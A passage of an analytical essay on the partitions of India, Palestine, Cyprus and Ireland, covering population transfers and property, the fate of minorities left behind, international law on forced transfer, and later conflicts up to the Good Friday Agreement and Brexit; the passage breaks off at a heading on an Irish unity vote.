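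In Palestine some fighting was likely whatever the United Nations decided. The Zionist leadership would not accept a single state with an Arab majority, and the Palestinian Arab leadership rejected both partition and the federal plan. Both sides had armed men, and Britain was leaving. But a war over some other plan might have killed fewer people and driven fewer from their homes.

For Cyprus, the answer depends on whether we imagine 1974 without the coup or only without the Turkish invasion. O'Leary does not find it credible that more people would have died without partition than died that year. If there had been no coup, he is almost certainly right, because there had been little fighting between the two communities for more than six years. If the coup had succeeded and Turkey had stayed out, Turkish Cypriots would have lived under Sampson, who had led armed attacks on them in 1963, and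 nobody can say how many of them he would have killed.

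## How populations were moved and what became of them

Partition drove far more people from their homes than it killed. Mearsheimer and Pape argued that governments could move people more humanely than militias would. Planners who hoped for the same in the 1930s and 1940s usually cited the 1923 exchange of minorities between Greece and Turkey.

### The Greek–Turkish exchange of 1923

Greece sent an army into western Anatolia in 1919 and lost the war there in 1922. The region's Orthodox Christians fled with the retreating Greek army, and many died, according to Koç University's *The Compulsory Population Exchange of 1923*. In January 1923, Greece and Turkey signed the *Convention Concerning the Exchange of Greek and Turkish Populations* at Lausanne. From 1 May, Orthodox Christians with Turkish nationality had to move to Greece, and Muslims with Greek nationality to Turkey. They would lose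 their old nationality and could not return to live there without official permission. The convention exempted the Greeks of Constantinople and the Muslims of Western Thrace.

Who had to leave depended on religion, not language. Turkish-speaking Christians from central Anatolia went to Greece, and Greek-speaking Muslims from Crete went to Turkey.

The convention also covered everyone who had left since October 1912, including most of the Orthodox refugees. Fewer than 200,000 Orthodox Christians still had to move, along with about 350,000 Muslims. The agreement forced most of the Muslims to leave, while most of the Christians had already fled and now could not return.

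The property terms allowed emigrants to take their belongings without paying duty. A commission of Greek, Turkish and neutral members would value the land and houses they left, and their new country would in principle give them property of the same kind and value. But the commission could not get through the claims. In 1930 the two governments cancelled the claims and kept the abandoned property, so refugees received whatever their new country could afford. Greece had to borrow heavily abroad to resettle its refugees, and epidemics killed many in the crowded camps.

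Relations between Greece and Turkey improved after the population exchange, and they signed a treaty of friendship in 1930. But both governments had wanted the exchange, and their war had already settled who would rule Anatolia.

### Peel's proposal for Palestine

The Peel Commission's *Summary of the Report of the Palestine Royal Commission* (1937) praised the "courage" of the Greek and Turkish statesmen who had agreed to exchange populations, and hoped Arab and Jewish leaders would follow their example. About 225,000 Arabs lived in the area it assigned to the Jewish state, not counting the mixed towns that Britain would keep for a time. Only about 1,250 Jews lived in the area of the Arab state. What the commission called an exchange would have moved about 180 Arabs for every Jew. It preferred an agreement between the two sides, but also proposed that Parliament help pay for a transfer "voluntary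 or otherwise".

The commission admitted that Greece had spare land for its refugees and that Palestine did not. It hoped that irrigation in Transjordan, Beersheba and the Jordan Valley would create enough land, though nobody had yet surveyed what was possible. It was less careful in describing the exchange between Greece and Turkey, which it said had moved 1.3 million Greeks and 400,000 Turks in about eighteen months. It did not mention that most of the Greeks had fled before the exchange began.

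In *Cutting Out the Ulcer and Washing Away the Incubus of the Past*, Moses (2020) traces how policy analysts in the 1930s came to defend population transfer as a modern way to prevent ethnic civil war. The British government, however, ruled out compulsory transfer in December 1937, and the 1938 inquiry concluded that voluntary transfer would not solve the problem.

### Punjab and Bengal

No one kept a full count of the people who crossed the new borders in 1947. Bharadwaj, Khwaja and Mian (2008), in *The Big March*, estimated the number from the censuses of 1931 and 1951, leaving out the 1941 census because most demographers consider it unreliable. Officials had redrawn many districts between those years, so they used old maps to match the districts, which left 287 areas they could compare.

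Arrivals were easier to count than departures because the 1951 censuses of India and Pakistan asked people whether they had moved because of partition. The total was 14.5 million. To estimate departures, Bharadwaj and his co-authors calculated how large each district's religious minority would have been in 1951 without partition. They started from the growth of the local majority and adjusted it by the ratio between the two groups' growth rates from 1901 to 1921. In their example, a district had 100,000 Muslims in 1931 and should have had 200,000 by 1951. If the census found only 50,000, then 150,000 had left. Across the subcontinent, they estimated 17.9 million departures.

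"The Big March: Migratory Flows after the Partition of India" estimates that 3.4 million more people left than arrived. It suggests that most of these missing people probably died, though some may have gone to other countries. The figure is sensitive to error because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If the estimate of departures were 10 per cent too high, correcting it would remove nearly half of the missing people from the count. The paper advises caution, particularly about Bengal, where the famine of 1943–44 had disrupted normal population growth.

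The estimate for the Punjab border is firmer. About 2.2 million people went missing there, roughly 16 per cent of the migrants on each side, and a separate demographic study estimated between 2.2 and 2.9 million. Both figures are several times O'Leary's main range for deaths, perhaps partly because they include people who died of hunger and disease.

In Indian Punjab the Muslim share of the population fell from 30 per cent in 1931 to less than 2 per cent in 1951, and in Pakistani Punjab the Hindu and Sikh share fell from 22 per cent to 0.16 per cent. Amritsar district had more than half a million Muslims before partition and about 4,000 afterwards. The Government of India (2026) acknowledges in an exhibition that there was no comprehensive plan for this movement. In September 1947, when millions were already fleeing, the two governments accepted that the minorities would have to leave, and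 soldiers began to escort trains, lorries and long columns of people on foot.

Refugees tended to settle in places that others had just left. Delhi, for example, lost about 450,000 people and gained about 500,000. Bharadwaj and colleagues suspect that officials gave the newcomers the empty houses and land, although they cannot prove it from their data. If so, resettling each family made it harder for the previous occupants to return. In a companion paper, *The Partition of India*, Bharadwaj, Khwaja and Mian found that literacy rose by 16 per cent more in districts with larger inflows, because the migrants were better educated.

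Movement in Bengal was much slower. By 1951 only about 6 per cent of the population had left each side, and minorities still made up 19 per cent of the west and 22 per cent of the east. The Indian government had helped people to change places in Punjab but tried to prevent this in Bengal. The flow also varied greatly over short distances. Nadia and Murshidabad are both border districts in West Bengal, but Nadia took in about 427,000 migrants and Murshidabad about 59,000, probably because more Muslims had left Nadia. These figures exclude people who moved later. Many more Hindus left the east after riots in 1950 and 1964, and about ten million people fled to India during the war of 1971, although most went home when it ended.

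### Palestinian refugees and Jews from Arab countries

Historians broadly agree on how many Palestinians lost their homes in the war of 1947–49, but not on why they left. For many years, Israeli officials maintained that Arab leaders had told the Palestinians to leave and promised they would return behind the victorious Arab armies. Palestinian historians such as Walid Khalidi, and later the Israeli historian Ilan Pappé, argued that Zionist leaders planned to expel them. Benny Morris, who worked through the Israeli archives in the 1980s, concluded that the causes varied from place to place and that there was no master plan.

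Some evidence supports the first account. In April 1948 Arab leaders in Haifa chose to evacuate their community rather than accept the Haganah's truce terms, although the city's Jewish mayor begged them to stay. Arab commanders also ordered women and children out of some villages. But researchers who searched transcripts of Arab radio broadcasts from 1948 found no general order to leave and some appeals to stay.

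Pappé and Khalidi rely heavily on Plan Dalet, which the Haganah, the main Jewish militia, adopted in March 1948. It allowed commanders to destroy villages and expel the inhabitants if they resisted. In July Israeli troops acting on written orders expelled at least 50,000 people from the towns of Lydda and Ramle. Yet the army let the people of Nazareth stay that month, which is hard to explain if the government had ordered commanders to empty every Arab town. Defenders of the expulsion thesis reply that a common understanding among commanders could have produced much the same result as an order.

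Many people also fled out of fear before any soldiers arrived, especially after Jewish fighters killed more than a hundred villagers at Deir Yassin in April 1948. An Israeli intelligence officer reviewed the exodus at the end of June. He attributed about 70 per cent of the departures to attacks by Jewish forces and the fear they caused, and only about 5 per cent to Arab orders. His report is good evidence because he wrote it at the time, for his own side. It undermines the claim that Arab leaders caused most of the flight, but does not settle whether Israeli leaders had intended it from the start.

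In the summer of 1948, Israel decided not to let the Palestinian refugees return. In December the United Nations General Assembly resolved that those who wished to live at peace with their neighbours should be able to go home, and that the others should receive compensation. The following year Israel offered to take back about 100,000 people as part of a general peace, but the Arab states refused. In *The Dark Side of Nation-States*, a history of ethnic cleansing in Europe, Philipp Ther argues that flight becomes ethnic cleansing when a government keeps refugees out because of their ethnicity. By that definition, even the Palestinians who left Haifa on their own leaders' advice became victims of ethnic cleansing. The United Nations agency for Palestinian refugees now has nearly six million people registered because it includes the descendants of those who fled.

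More than 800,000 Jews left Arab countries over the following decades, also for varied reasons, and most went to Israel. Most of Yemen's Jews left on an airlift in 1949 and 1950, many for religious reasons as well as out of fear. In Iraq, a mob had killed about 180 Jews in 1941. The government let Jews leave in 1950 if they gave up their citizenship, and it froze their property once most had registered to go. Egypt expelled thousands after the Suez war of 1956. Many Moroccan Jews left more gradually, for economic, religious and political reasons.

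Israeli governments have often described the two movements as an exchange of populations. The numbers are similar, and refugees in both groups lost much property. But nobody agreed to an exchange, and the Palestinians had no say in what Iraq or Egypt did. The newcomers to Israel became citizens at once, while most Palestinian refugees outside Jordan remained stateless.

### The 1975 agreement in Cyprus

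The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre's *Cyprus* (2009) estimates that the war of 1974 displaced up to 162,000 Greek Cypriots and up to 48,000 Turkish Cypriots. Some of the Turkish Cypriots had already lost their homes in the fighting of 1963–64.

In August 1975 the two communities' negotiators met in Vienna. According to the United Nations' *Interim Report of the Secretary-General Pursuant to Security Council Resolution 370 (1975)* (1975), they agreed that Turkish Cypriots still in the south could move north with help from the peacekeepers. Greek Cypriots in the north could stay, with schools, doctors and freedom of movement, or go south if they asked to and nobody had put pressure on them.

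The United Nations' *Third Interim Report of the Secretary-General Pursuant to Security Council Resolution 370* (1975) records that peacekeepers had helped 8,033 Turkish Cypriots move north by 7 September. Only 296 Greek Cypriots had gone back to the north, and 149 had moved south. Most people had fled a year before the agreement, though writers often call it a population exchange. It gave almost no Greek Cypriots a way to return home, and those who had stayed in the north soon began to leave.

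The two sides still disagree about whether the move was voluntary. Turkish Cypriot authorities say displacement on the island ended with the agreement. *The Cyprus Question*, published by the Government of Cyprus, claims that Turkey's policy forced the Turkish Cypriots to go north. Many of them had good reasons of their own to leave, after eleven years of insecurity and a war in which Greek Cypriot gunmen had massacred whole villages.

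### Ireland

No government organised a transfer in Ireland, but people still moved. The number of Protestants and other non-Catholics in the twenty-six counties fell from about 327,000 in 1911 to about 221,000 in 1926. The departure of British soldiers and their families, deaths in the First World War and ordinary emigration account for much of this fall. Republicans also burned out or threatened some Protestants between 1920 and 1923. The historian Andy Bielenberg estimated that at most about 16,000 left because of intimidation, though others think fear played a larger part. In the north, rioters drove thousands of Catholics from their homes, and some fled to Dublin or Glasgow.

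Irish people could still cross the border freely and live on either side, and those who left kept legal title to their land. Britain also compensated some loyalists who had fled the south. Ireland therefore has no large class of refugees with claims against the other side, although its border has been disputed for most of a century.

### Who owns the empty houses

In every case except Ireland, governments used the property of people who had left to house those who arrived:

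| | Could people return? | What happened to their property |
|---|---|---|
| Greece and Turkey | Only with official permission | The governments kept it and cancelled the claims in 1930. |
| Punjab | Almost never | Each government used it to settle incoming refugees. |
| Bengal | Yes, for a time, under an agreement of 1950 | Some owners recovered, sold or swapped it, and others lost it. |
| Palestine | Only a small number | Israel took it over under laws on absentees' property. |
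| Cyprus | Not to the north, except as foreigners | The south held it in trust, and the north gave titles to new owners. |
| Ireland | Yes | Owners kept their title. |

The two Cypriot authorities treated property differently because they wanted different settlements. The Republic of Cyprus still expected the refugees to go home, so it let about 25,000 displaced Greek Cypriots use Turkish Cypriot houses and land without owning them. The northern authorities regarded the separation as permanent, so they gave displaced Turkish Cypriots title to Greek Cypriot houses in exchange for their claims in the south. The southern policy also maintained the Republic's territorial claim. Children could inherit refugee status and its benefits from displaced fathers but not from displaced mothers. The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre suspected that the government was trying to preserve a displaced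 population without letting it grow to include everyone.

Greek Cypriots took their claims to the European Court of Human Rights. Titina Loizidou had left land behind in Kyrenia, and in 1996 the court ruled that she still owned it and that Turkey was violating her rights by keeping her out. Turkey eventually paid her compensation, but she did not get the land back. In 2001 the court ruled the same way on the displaced owners as a group, in a case that Cyprus brought against Turkey. The Greek Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Displaced persons* says that Turkey has not complied with that judgment.

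After more such cases, the court told Turkey to provide a remedy of its own, and the northern authorities set up an Immovable Property Commission in 2006. It can return property, exchange it or pay compensation. By May 2009 it had received 390 applications and decided 59, mostly by awarding compensation.

In *Demopoulos v. Turkey* (2010) the court rejected eight Greek Cypriot claims because the owners had not gone to the commission first. The applicants had objected that the president of the unrecognised northern state appoints all the commission's members, but the judges considered it accessible and effective (Strasbourg Observers, 2010). They also reasoned that after some thirty-five years, it would be arbitrary to make Turkey return every property regardless of who now lived there.

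The court therefore protected the owners' title but not their return. This may be the fairest result available once a second family has lived in a house for decades. It also means a government can make return less likely by moving new people in and waiting.

### Forced transfer in international law

The exchange of 1923 would almost certainly be illegal today. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 forbids an occupying power to deport or forcibly transfer people from the territory it occupies, whatever its motive. The occupier may evacuate an area for the inhabitants' safety or for pressing military reasons, but must bring them back once the fighting there has ended. A protocol of 1977 places similar limits on displacement in civil wars. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes forcible transfer a crime against humanity when it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians.

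An agreement between leaders does not make a transfer lawful. Judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that military commanders cannot consent on behalf of the people they move, and that someone who boards a bus because he fears for his life has not chosen freely. An aid agency's involvement does not make a transfer lawful either. The tribunal imposed long sentences for crimes connected with ethnic cleansing, though it treated only the massacre at Srebrenica as genocide.

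Governments may still escort people who genuinely want to leave. The law therefore allows part of what Kaufmann recommended, protecting refugees in flight, but it forbids completing the separation by moving people who would rather stay.

### Whether organised transfer would have saved lives

Once people are already fleeing, there is a strong case for organising their journey. The Turkish Cypriots who went north in 1975 travelled with United Nations help, and the Muslims who left Greece after 1923 suffered much less violence than the Christians who had fled Anatolia. The Allies agreed at Potsdam in 1945 that the removal of Germans from eastern Europe should be "orderly and humane". Many still arrived cold, hungry and destitute, but far more died in the flight and unorganised expulsions before the agreement took effect than died afterwards. In Punjab, more soldiers, food and clean water on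 the roads could have saved hundreds of thousands of people if the estimates of the missing are even roughly right.

These comparisons make organised transfer look better than they should, because most of the organised movements took place after the fighting had stopped. They do not show that an escort would have worked during a war. *The Dark Side of Nation-States* also lists agreed resettlement as the most frequent form of ethnic cleansing, so suffering often followed an agreement.

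The case for moving people before the violence starts is much weaker. By 1951, about 10.7 million people had moved between India and Pakistan in the west. At the pace the Peel Commission attributed to the Greek–Turkish exchange, moving that many would have taken more than nine years, but Mountbatten allowed ten weeks between announcing partition and independence. The governments would also have had to force out people who did not yet want to leave, which could have started the killing they hoped to avoid.

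A planned population exchange might have moved far too many people. Radcliffe's line left about 17.5 million people in a local minority in Bengal, and fewer than 5 million of them had moved away by 1951. A complete exchange there might have spared some families from later riots, but it would have uprooted more than 12 million people who stayed. In June 1947 nobody could have known that almost all of Punjab's minorities would flee and most of Bengal's would not.

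## Minorities left on the wrong side of the border

Most of Bengal's minorities stayed where they were in 1947, as most Catholics in Northern Ireland had after Ireland was partitioned. O'Leary calls such groups "orphaned minorities". Some, like the Catholics of Tyrone or the Arabs of Nazareth, would have belonged to the majority in an undivided country. Others, like the Protestants of Dublin, had once been a dominant minority. He thinks those who would have been in the majority often lose twice, because they may never have shared in their own group's self-government and now live under another group's.

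### What a border does to a minority

Muslims made up about a quarter of undivided India but only a tenth of India after partition. Before 1947 the Muslim League could demand as many seats as Hindus in the cabinet, legislature and courts, but nobody could plausibly make that demand for a tenth of the population.

A minority left behind by partition also loses allies and leaders. Muslims in Delhi and Lucknow no longer shared a parliament with the Muslims of Punjab and East Bengal, and many of their own politicians and officials left for Pakistan. The Arabs who remained in Israel were mostly villagers, because most of the lawyers, merchants and politicians of Haifa and Jaffa had gone.

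After a partition, the majority may suspect that the minority who stayed are loyal to the state across the border. Basil Brooke, later prime minister of Northern Ireland, urged Protestants in 1933 not to employ Catholics because he considered them disloyal. The Quint's *The Delhi Pact* (2017) describes similar suspicion of minorities in both India and Pakistan in 1950.

The census figures show how differently these minorities fared afterwards:

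| | Group's share of the undivided country | Share soon after partition | Recent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholics in Northern Ireland | 74% | 34% (1926) | 42% (2021) |
| Arabs in Israel | 67% | 14% (1949) | About 21%, including East Jerusalem |
| Muslims in India | 24% | 10% (1951) | 14% (2011) |
| Hindus in West Pakistan, now Pakistan | 66% | Under 2% (1951) | 2% (2023) |
| Hindus in East Bengal, now Bangladesh | 66% | 22% (1951) | 8% (2022) |
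| Greek Cypriots in the north | 78% | About 20,000 people (August 1974) | About 300 people |

Higher birth rates explain most of the growth of the minorities in Northern Ireland, Israel and India. Emigration explains most of the minority's decline in East Bengal and nearly all of it in northern Cyprus.

### The hostage theory

In the 1940s the Muslim League had to persuade Muslims in provinces such as the United Provinces, now Uttar Pradesh, to support a Pakistan that would not include them. The historian Venkat Dhulipala described one of its arguments in an interview with Ashraf (2016), *On the Partition issue, Jinnah and Ambedkar were on the same page*. Both new countries would have large religious minorities, so if Hindus mistreated Muslims in India, Muslims could retaliate against Hindus and Sikhs in Pakistan. Fear of retaliation would protect both minorities. Dhulipala compares this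 "hostage population theory" to mutually assured destruction in the Cold War.

The League also offered gentler assurances. It promised a treaty on minority rights, and a local official in Bareilly said that people would still be able to take the train to Peshawar. Dhulipala's *Between Jinnah and Toba Tek Singh* (2014) adds that many Muslims in the United Provinces expected Pakistan to be strong enough to protect those who stayed behind. But by Dhulipala's account, Jinnah told audiences there that he would accept their being crushed if it freed the Muslims of the Muslim-majority provinces.

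Some of the sharpest criticism of the hostage theory came from Muslim scholars allied with the Congress. Maulana Sajjad of Bihar called it mad and without precedent, and said Islamic law could not justify violence against innocent people. Maulana Seoharvi thought it would not work because the Hindus and Sikhs of Pakistan were too wealthy, educated and numerous for the government to retaliate against them. Shabbir Ahmad Usmani, a leading scholar on the League's side, endorsed the theory.

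The threat of retaliation can restrain a government that controls its people, but it gives everyone else an excuse for revenge. Suppose the river becomes the border in the invented district of twenty villages. The Red government on the west bank rules 3,800 Greens, and the Green government on the east bank rules 5,000 Reds. Each government has a reason to protect its minority. But a Red gang that wants a Green family's farm loses nothing if Greens across the river take revenge on Reds it doesn't know. If they do, Red refugees arrive on the west bank with stories of murder and nowhere to live, and more people there want the Greens gone.

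This is roughly what happened in 1947. The attackers in Bihar had already avenged Noakhali on Muslims who had nothing to do with it. In Delhi that September, Hindu and Sikh refugees from western Punjab joined in attacks on Muslims and took over their houses. Seoharvi was wrong to think wealth would protect Pakistan's minorities, since it gave attackers more to steal. By the end of the year, almost no minorities were left on either side of Punjab to serve as hostages.

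Bengal partly supports the theory. Both halves had large minorities, so both sides had much to lose, and the province was fairly quiet in August 1947. But Punjab also had large minorities on both sides of the line, so a balance of hostages was clearly not enough to prevent violence.

### The Nehru–Liaquat pact

The calm in Bengal ended early in 1950, when Muslims attacked Hindus in East Bengal and Hindus attacked Muslims in and around Calcutta. Many Indians called for war. Free Press Journal's *Liaquat–Nehru Pact* cites estimates that more than a million people crossed the border in one direction or the other that year.

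On 8 April 1950 Nehru and Liaquat Ali Khan, Pakistan's prime minister, signed the *Nehru-Liaquat Agreement* in Delhi. In it, the governments of India and Pakistan promised minorities "complete equality of citizenship, irrespective of religion", security of life and property, and equal access to public office and the armed forces. The governments also told minorities to be loyal to the state they lived in and to take their grievances to its government.

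*The Making of South Asia's Minorities* (Raghavan, 2016) argues that the pact made each government accountable to the other for its minorities, and that both signed because they needed to control migration. As in the hostage theory, but without the violence, each government would treat its minority well and expect the other to do the same. This put minorities in an awkward position, though. A Hindu in Dhaka had to look to Pakistan for protection, but Pakistan had accepted that India could complain on his behalf, which could make him look like India's client.

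The pact helped at first. LawStreet, an Indian legal news site, says both countries set up minority commissions, the rioting in Calcutta stopped and Hindu migration into West Bengal slowed for a time. But Syama Prasad Mookerjee resigned from Nehru's cabinet over the pact because he believed Pakistan would not keep it. In October Pakistan's law minister, Jogendra Nath Mandal, a Hindu from one of the lowest castes, resigned and moved to India, saying the government had failed to protect Hindus. In 1956 Pakistan adopted a constitution that allowed only a Muslim to be president, which seems to conflict with equal access to office.

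The violence returned in January 1964, after a holy relic disappeared from a shrine in Kashmir. India TV reports that attacks on Hindus in East Pakistan continued for days after the relic was found. It blames Pakistan for breaking the pact, but Hindus in Calcutta also killed Muslims in revenge that month. The pact had probably helped to prevent a war in 1950, but it had no court or police force to enforce it, and neither government could stop local people from punishing their neighbours for events across the border.

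### Muslims in India and Hindus in Pakistan

India's 1950 constitution gave Muslims equal citizenship and the vote, but no separate electorates or reserved seats in parliament. Officials could seize the property of Muslims they suspected of planning to leave for Pakistan. In 2006 a government committee under the judge Rajinder Sachar found that Muslims were poorer than average and held only about 3 per cent of senior civil service posts. In 2024 Muslims won 24 of the 543 seats in the lower house, about 4 per cent.

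Riots in India have killed thousands of people since independence, including more than 1,000 in Gujarat in 2002, and most of the dead were Muslims. Yet India's Muslims, who numbered about 172 million in 2011, have never fought a general war against the state. The main exception is the long insurgency in Kashmir, where Muslims are the majority and which Pakistan claims.

Most Hindus in Pakistan live in the southern province of Sindh, which had much less violence than Punjab in 1947. According to Ashraf's interview, Pakistan stopped some low-caste Hindus from leaving, and Liaquat reportedly asked who would clean Karachi's streets and latrines if they went. From 1985 to 2002 Hindus could vote only for separate minority candidates in national elections, so Muslim politicians had little reason to court them. Human rights groups still report forced conversions and marriages of Hindu girls. Hindus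 have suffered under these conditions but have not rebelled, and they are too few and too poor to have much chance of success if they did.

In East Pakistan, the government took over Hindu land as "enemy property" after the 1965 war with India, and the army singled out Hindus in 1971. Bangladesh kept a version of the property law for decades after independence. Many Hindu families left, a few at a time, often after losing land.

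### Catholics in Northern Ireland

Catholics in Northern Ireland could vote in parliamentary elections on the same terms as Protestants, but unionists had a permanent majority and governed alone for half a century. Local councils mattered more in daily life, and the unionist government abolished proportional representation in council elections in 1922. Only householders, their spouses and some owners of business property could vote in them. Britain dropped similar rules after the Second World War, but Northern Ireland kept them until 1969.

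The wards in Derry gave unionists control of a city with a large Catholic majority. An official inquiry under Lord Cameron published these figures for the electorate of 1967:

| Ward | Catholic voters | Other voters | Councillors elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 10,047 | 1,138 | 8 non-unionists |
| North | 2,530 | 3,946 | 8 unionists |
| Waterside | 1,852 | 3,697 | 4 unionists |
| Total | 14,429 | 8,781 | 12 unionists, 8 non-unionists |

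The boundaries packed most Catholic voters into one ward, where their candidates won by far more votes than they needed. That ward also had about 1,400 voters for each councillor, compared with about 1,000 in the other two.

Because the vote came with the house, councils allocated votes when they allocated houses. A council with a narrow unionist majority could lose power by housing too many Catholics, or by housing them in the wrong ward. In 1968 Dungannon council gave a house in the village of Caledon to a single Protestant woman of nineteen while Catholic families waited, and a nationalist member of parliament occupied it in protest. The political scientist John Whyte reviewed the evidence in 1983 and found that discrimination was worst in the west, where unionists were outnumbered or nearly so. In some other areas Catholics got a fair share of public housing.

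By the late 1960s only about one police officer in ten was Catholic, and the part-time Special Constabulary was still almost entirely Protestant. A 1922 law let the government imprison people without trial. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) attacked targets along the border from 1956 to 1962 but got little support from northern Catholics and gave up.

The civil rights movement that began in 1967 mostly asked for British rights, such as an equal vote in local elections and fair housing, instead of a united Ireland. In October 1968 police beat its marchers in Derry with batons in front of television cameras. Northern Ireland's prime minister, Terence O'Neill, promised reforms, but they came too late for many Catholics and went too far for many unionists. He resigned the following April. In August 1969 residents of the Bogside, a Catholic district of Derry, fought the police for three days. Protestant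 crowds burned Catholic streets in Belfast, and Britain sent in troops.

### Palestinian citizens of Israel

About 160,000 Arabs remained in Israel at the end of 1949. They had citizenship and could vote, but most lived under a military government until 1966. They needed permits to leave their districts, and military courts could try them for security offences. The state took much of their land. It also classed tens of thousands of them as absentees because they had left their homes during the war, even though they were still in the country, and took their property. In October 1956, as war with Egypt began, border police at Kafr Qasim killed nearly fifty villagers who were returning home unaware that a curfew was in force.

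Palestinian citizens of Israel now sit in parliament and on the Supreme Court, and in 2021 an independent Arab party joined a governing coalition for the first time. Their towns are still poorer than Jewish towns, and a 2018 law reserves the right of national self-determination in Israel for the Jewish people. Police killed thirteen Arabs during protests in October 2000, and Jews and Arabs attacked each other in several mixed cities in 2021. O'Leary thinks this treatment has damaged Israel's standing as a democracy and notes that some Israeli scholars call the country an ethnic democracy.

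Israel's Arab citizens have not waged a sustained revolt. Johnson notes that even Downes, who wanted to separate Israelis from Palestinians in the occupied territories, saw no need to move them. Downes credited a "successful system of control" that had kept them from organising. This may explain the years before 1966, but it does not fully explain the relative quiet since. The vote, rising incomes and fear of losing what they have probably matter too.

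### Greek Cypriots in the north

After the fighting of 1974, about 20,000 Greek Cypriots remained in the north, mostly on the remote Karpas peninsula. O'Leary says pressure led more than 10,000 of them to leave. Despite the promises in the 1975 agreement, the northern authorities restricted travel, censored schoolbooks and allowed no Greek Cypriot secondary school. Parents had to send older children south, and the authorities often refused to let them come back to live. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the restrictions on the Greek Cypriots in Karpas amounted to degrading treatment. A secondary school opened there in 2004, when only a few hundred Greek Cypriots were left, most of them elderly.

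### Johnson's three-sided contest

Johnson does not think a residual minority usually restarts a war by itself. He draws on the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas, who found that civilians in civil wars tend to cooperate with whoever controls their area, whatever their sympathies. A minority may therefore obey even a government that committed atrocities against its members, if that government has firm control. New states seldom have it, and because they have few resources to win people over, they rely on soldiers and police.

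Johnson describes several ways the resulting contest between the new state, the minority and its kin state can lead back to war. Leaders of the kin state may expect a rescue to make them popular and add grateful voters. Even if they don't want a war, their own public may not forgive them for abandoning relatives across the border. Private militias may also use the kin state as a base if its government quietly lets them or is too weak to stop them. These routes to war become more likely if one state gains strength relative to the other. The danger should fade as the new state establishes control and wartime loyalties weaken.

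The mechanism fits the early years of several partitions. In the spring of 1922 Michael Collins, then head of the Free State's provisional government, secretly helped to arm IRA units in Northern Ireland. Civil war broke out in the south that June, and his government soon had no resources to spare for the north. In Bengal in 1950, public anger over the treatment of Hindus brought India close to war with Pakistan.

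The Greek Cypriots in the north fit this pattern too. So few remain that the two sides have had no sizeable minority there to fight over. But the northern authorities achieved this partly by making life so hard that Greek Cypriots left, which is an uncomfortable example for anyone who recommends complete separation.

Johnson's theory explains Northern Ireland in 1969 less well. The state was nearly fifty years old, and on his account the danger should have faded long before. The kin state did become involved, but only after the riots had started. O'Leary says the Irish cabinet considered military action to protect northern Catholics, and that several accounts describe semi-official Irish money helping to set up the Provisional IRA, which fought Britain for most of the next three decades.

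### Discrimination and the loss of control

The decades before 1969 support O'Leary's view that loss of control, not mixing, caused the breakdown in Northern Ireland. Catholics and Protestants lived in much the same places in the 1930s and 1950s without a war. The change came when Catholics organised against discrimination, and the police attacked them and then failed to protect them.

Johnson could accept much of this, since his theory also depends on control. A defender of partition could make a better reply, that Unionists drew the wards and allocated the houses as they did because so many Catholics lived there and might one day vote to end the border. If Catholics had made up only 5 per cent of the population, Unionists would have had little reason to do this. The Irish Free State, whose Protestant minority was about 7 per cent by 1926, let Protestants keep their property, schools and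 votes, although Catholic teaching shaped its laws on divorce and contraception.

This reply explains why the unionists wanted to discriminate, but it doesn't show that they had to. Equal votes in council elections would not have threatened their majority in the Belfast parliament, and they conceded the principle within months of people marching for it. If they had conceded it in 1945, when Britain was reforming its own system, the civil rights movement would have had much less to march about. Some Catholics would still have wanted a united Ireland, and some of them might still have taken up arms, but the failure of the IRA's campaign of 1956 to 1962 suggests that few others would have followed them.

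## Whether the conflicts ended, froze or became disputes between states

By late 2026 only Ireland had a settlement that every government involved accepted. India and Pakistan had fired missiles at each other in 2025, foreign troops were preparing to enter Gaza, and the two Cypriot leaders still could not agree on how to restart negotiations. The decades since each partition are a long test of Kaufmann's prediction that separated groups would have little left to fight over.

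### The Troubles and the 1998 Agreement

Many Catholics in Northern Ireland at first welcomed the British troops who arrived in August 1969, because the troops stood between them and Protestant crowds. The Provisional IRA, which formed that winter, then tried to force Britain out by killing soldiers and police officers and bombing town centres. In August 1971 the unionist government began imprisoning suspects without trial, nearly all of them Catholics at first. In January 1972 British paratroopers shot dead thirteen people at a march in Derry, and two months later Britain suspended the Belfast parliament and began ruling Northern Ireland from London. Loyalist paramilitaries, who wanted Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, mostly killed Catholic civilians.

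About 3,500 people died in these years, known in Ireland as the Troubles. Republicans killed nearly 60 per cent of them, loyalists nearly 30 per cent, and British forces and the local police about 10 per cent. By O'Leary's figures, that is six to fifteen times as many as died in the violence of 1920–22, so the case that partition saved lives in Ireland is much weaker over eighty years than in the short run.

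On 10 April 1998 the British and Irish governments and most of Northern Ireland's parties reached the Good Friday, or Belfast, Agreement. It did not move the border. Unionists and nationalists would govern Northern Ireland together, ministers from north and south would meet in a joint council, and people born in Northern Ireland could be British, Irish or both. The Republic gave up its constitutional claim to Northern Ireland in return for a promise that Northern Ireland could leave the United Kingdom if a majority there voted to. In referendums that May, 71 per cent of voters in the north and 94 per cent in the south approved the agreement.

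The Agreement counts against Kaufmann's view that war destroys the possibility of ethnic cooperation. Former IRA commanders have sat in government with unionists who once refused to speak to them. Kaufmann could answer that Northern Ireland never came close to the mass killing for which he recommended separation, and that the shared government has worked badly. In November 2026 it still had no budget for the year, and ministers faced running out of legal authority to spend in January, according to The Irish Times' *Northern Secretary ‘does not detect’ conditions for a united Ireland poll* (2026). The government has been out of action for roughly a third of the time since it began in 1999, but none of these breakdowns has restarted the war.

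### The Irish border after Brexit

In 2016 the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union, although 56 per cent of voters in Northern Ireland voted to stay. At the time, goods crossed the Irish border without customs checks because the United Kingdom and Ireland both belonged to the EU's single market, and the British army had taken down its watchtowers after 1998. Once the two countries had different trade rules, officials had to check goods somewhere. Checks at the land border would have angered nationalists and might have given gunmen new targets. Unionists opposed checks at the ports facing Britain because these would treat Northern Ireland differently from the rest of the United Kingdom.

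London and Brussels chose to check goods at the ports. The Democratic Unionist Party, then the largest unionist party, brought down the power-sharing government in protest in 2022 and returned two years later, after negotiators had reduced the checks. A change in trade policy was enough to reopen the argument about the border, even though the border had not moved.

### The conditions for a vote on Irish unity

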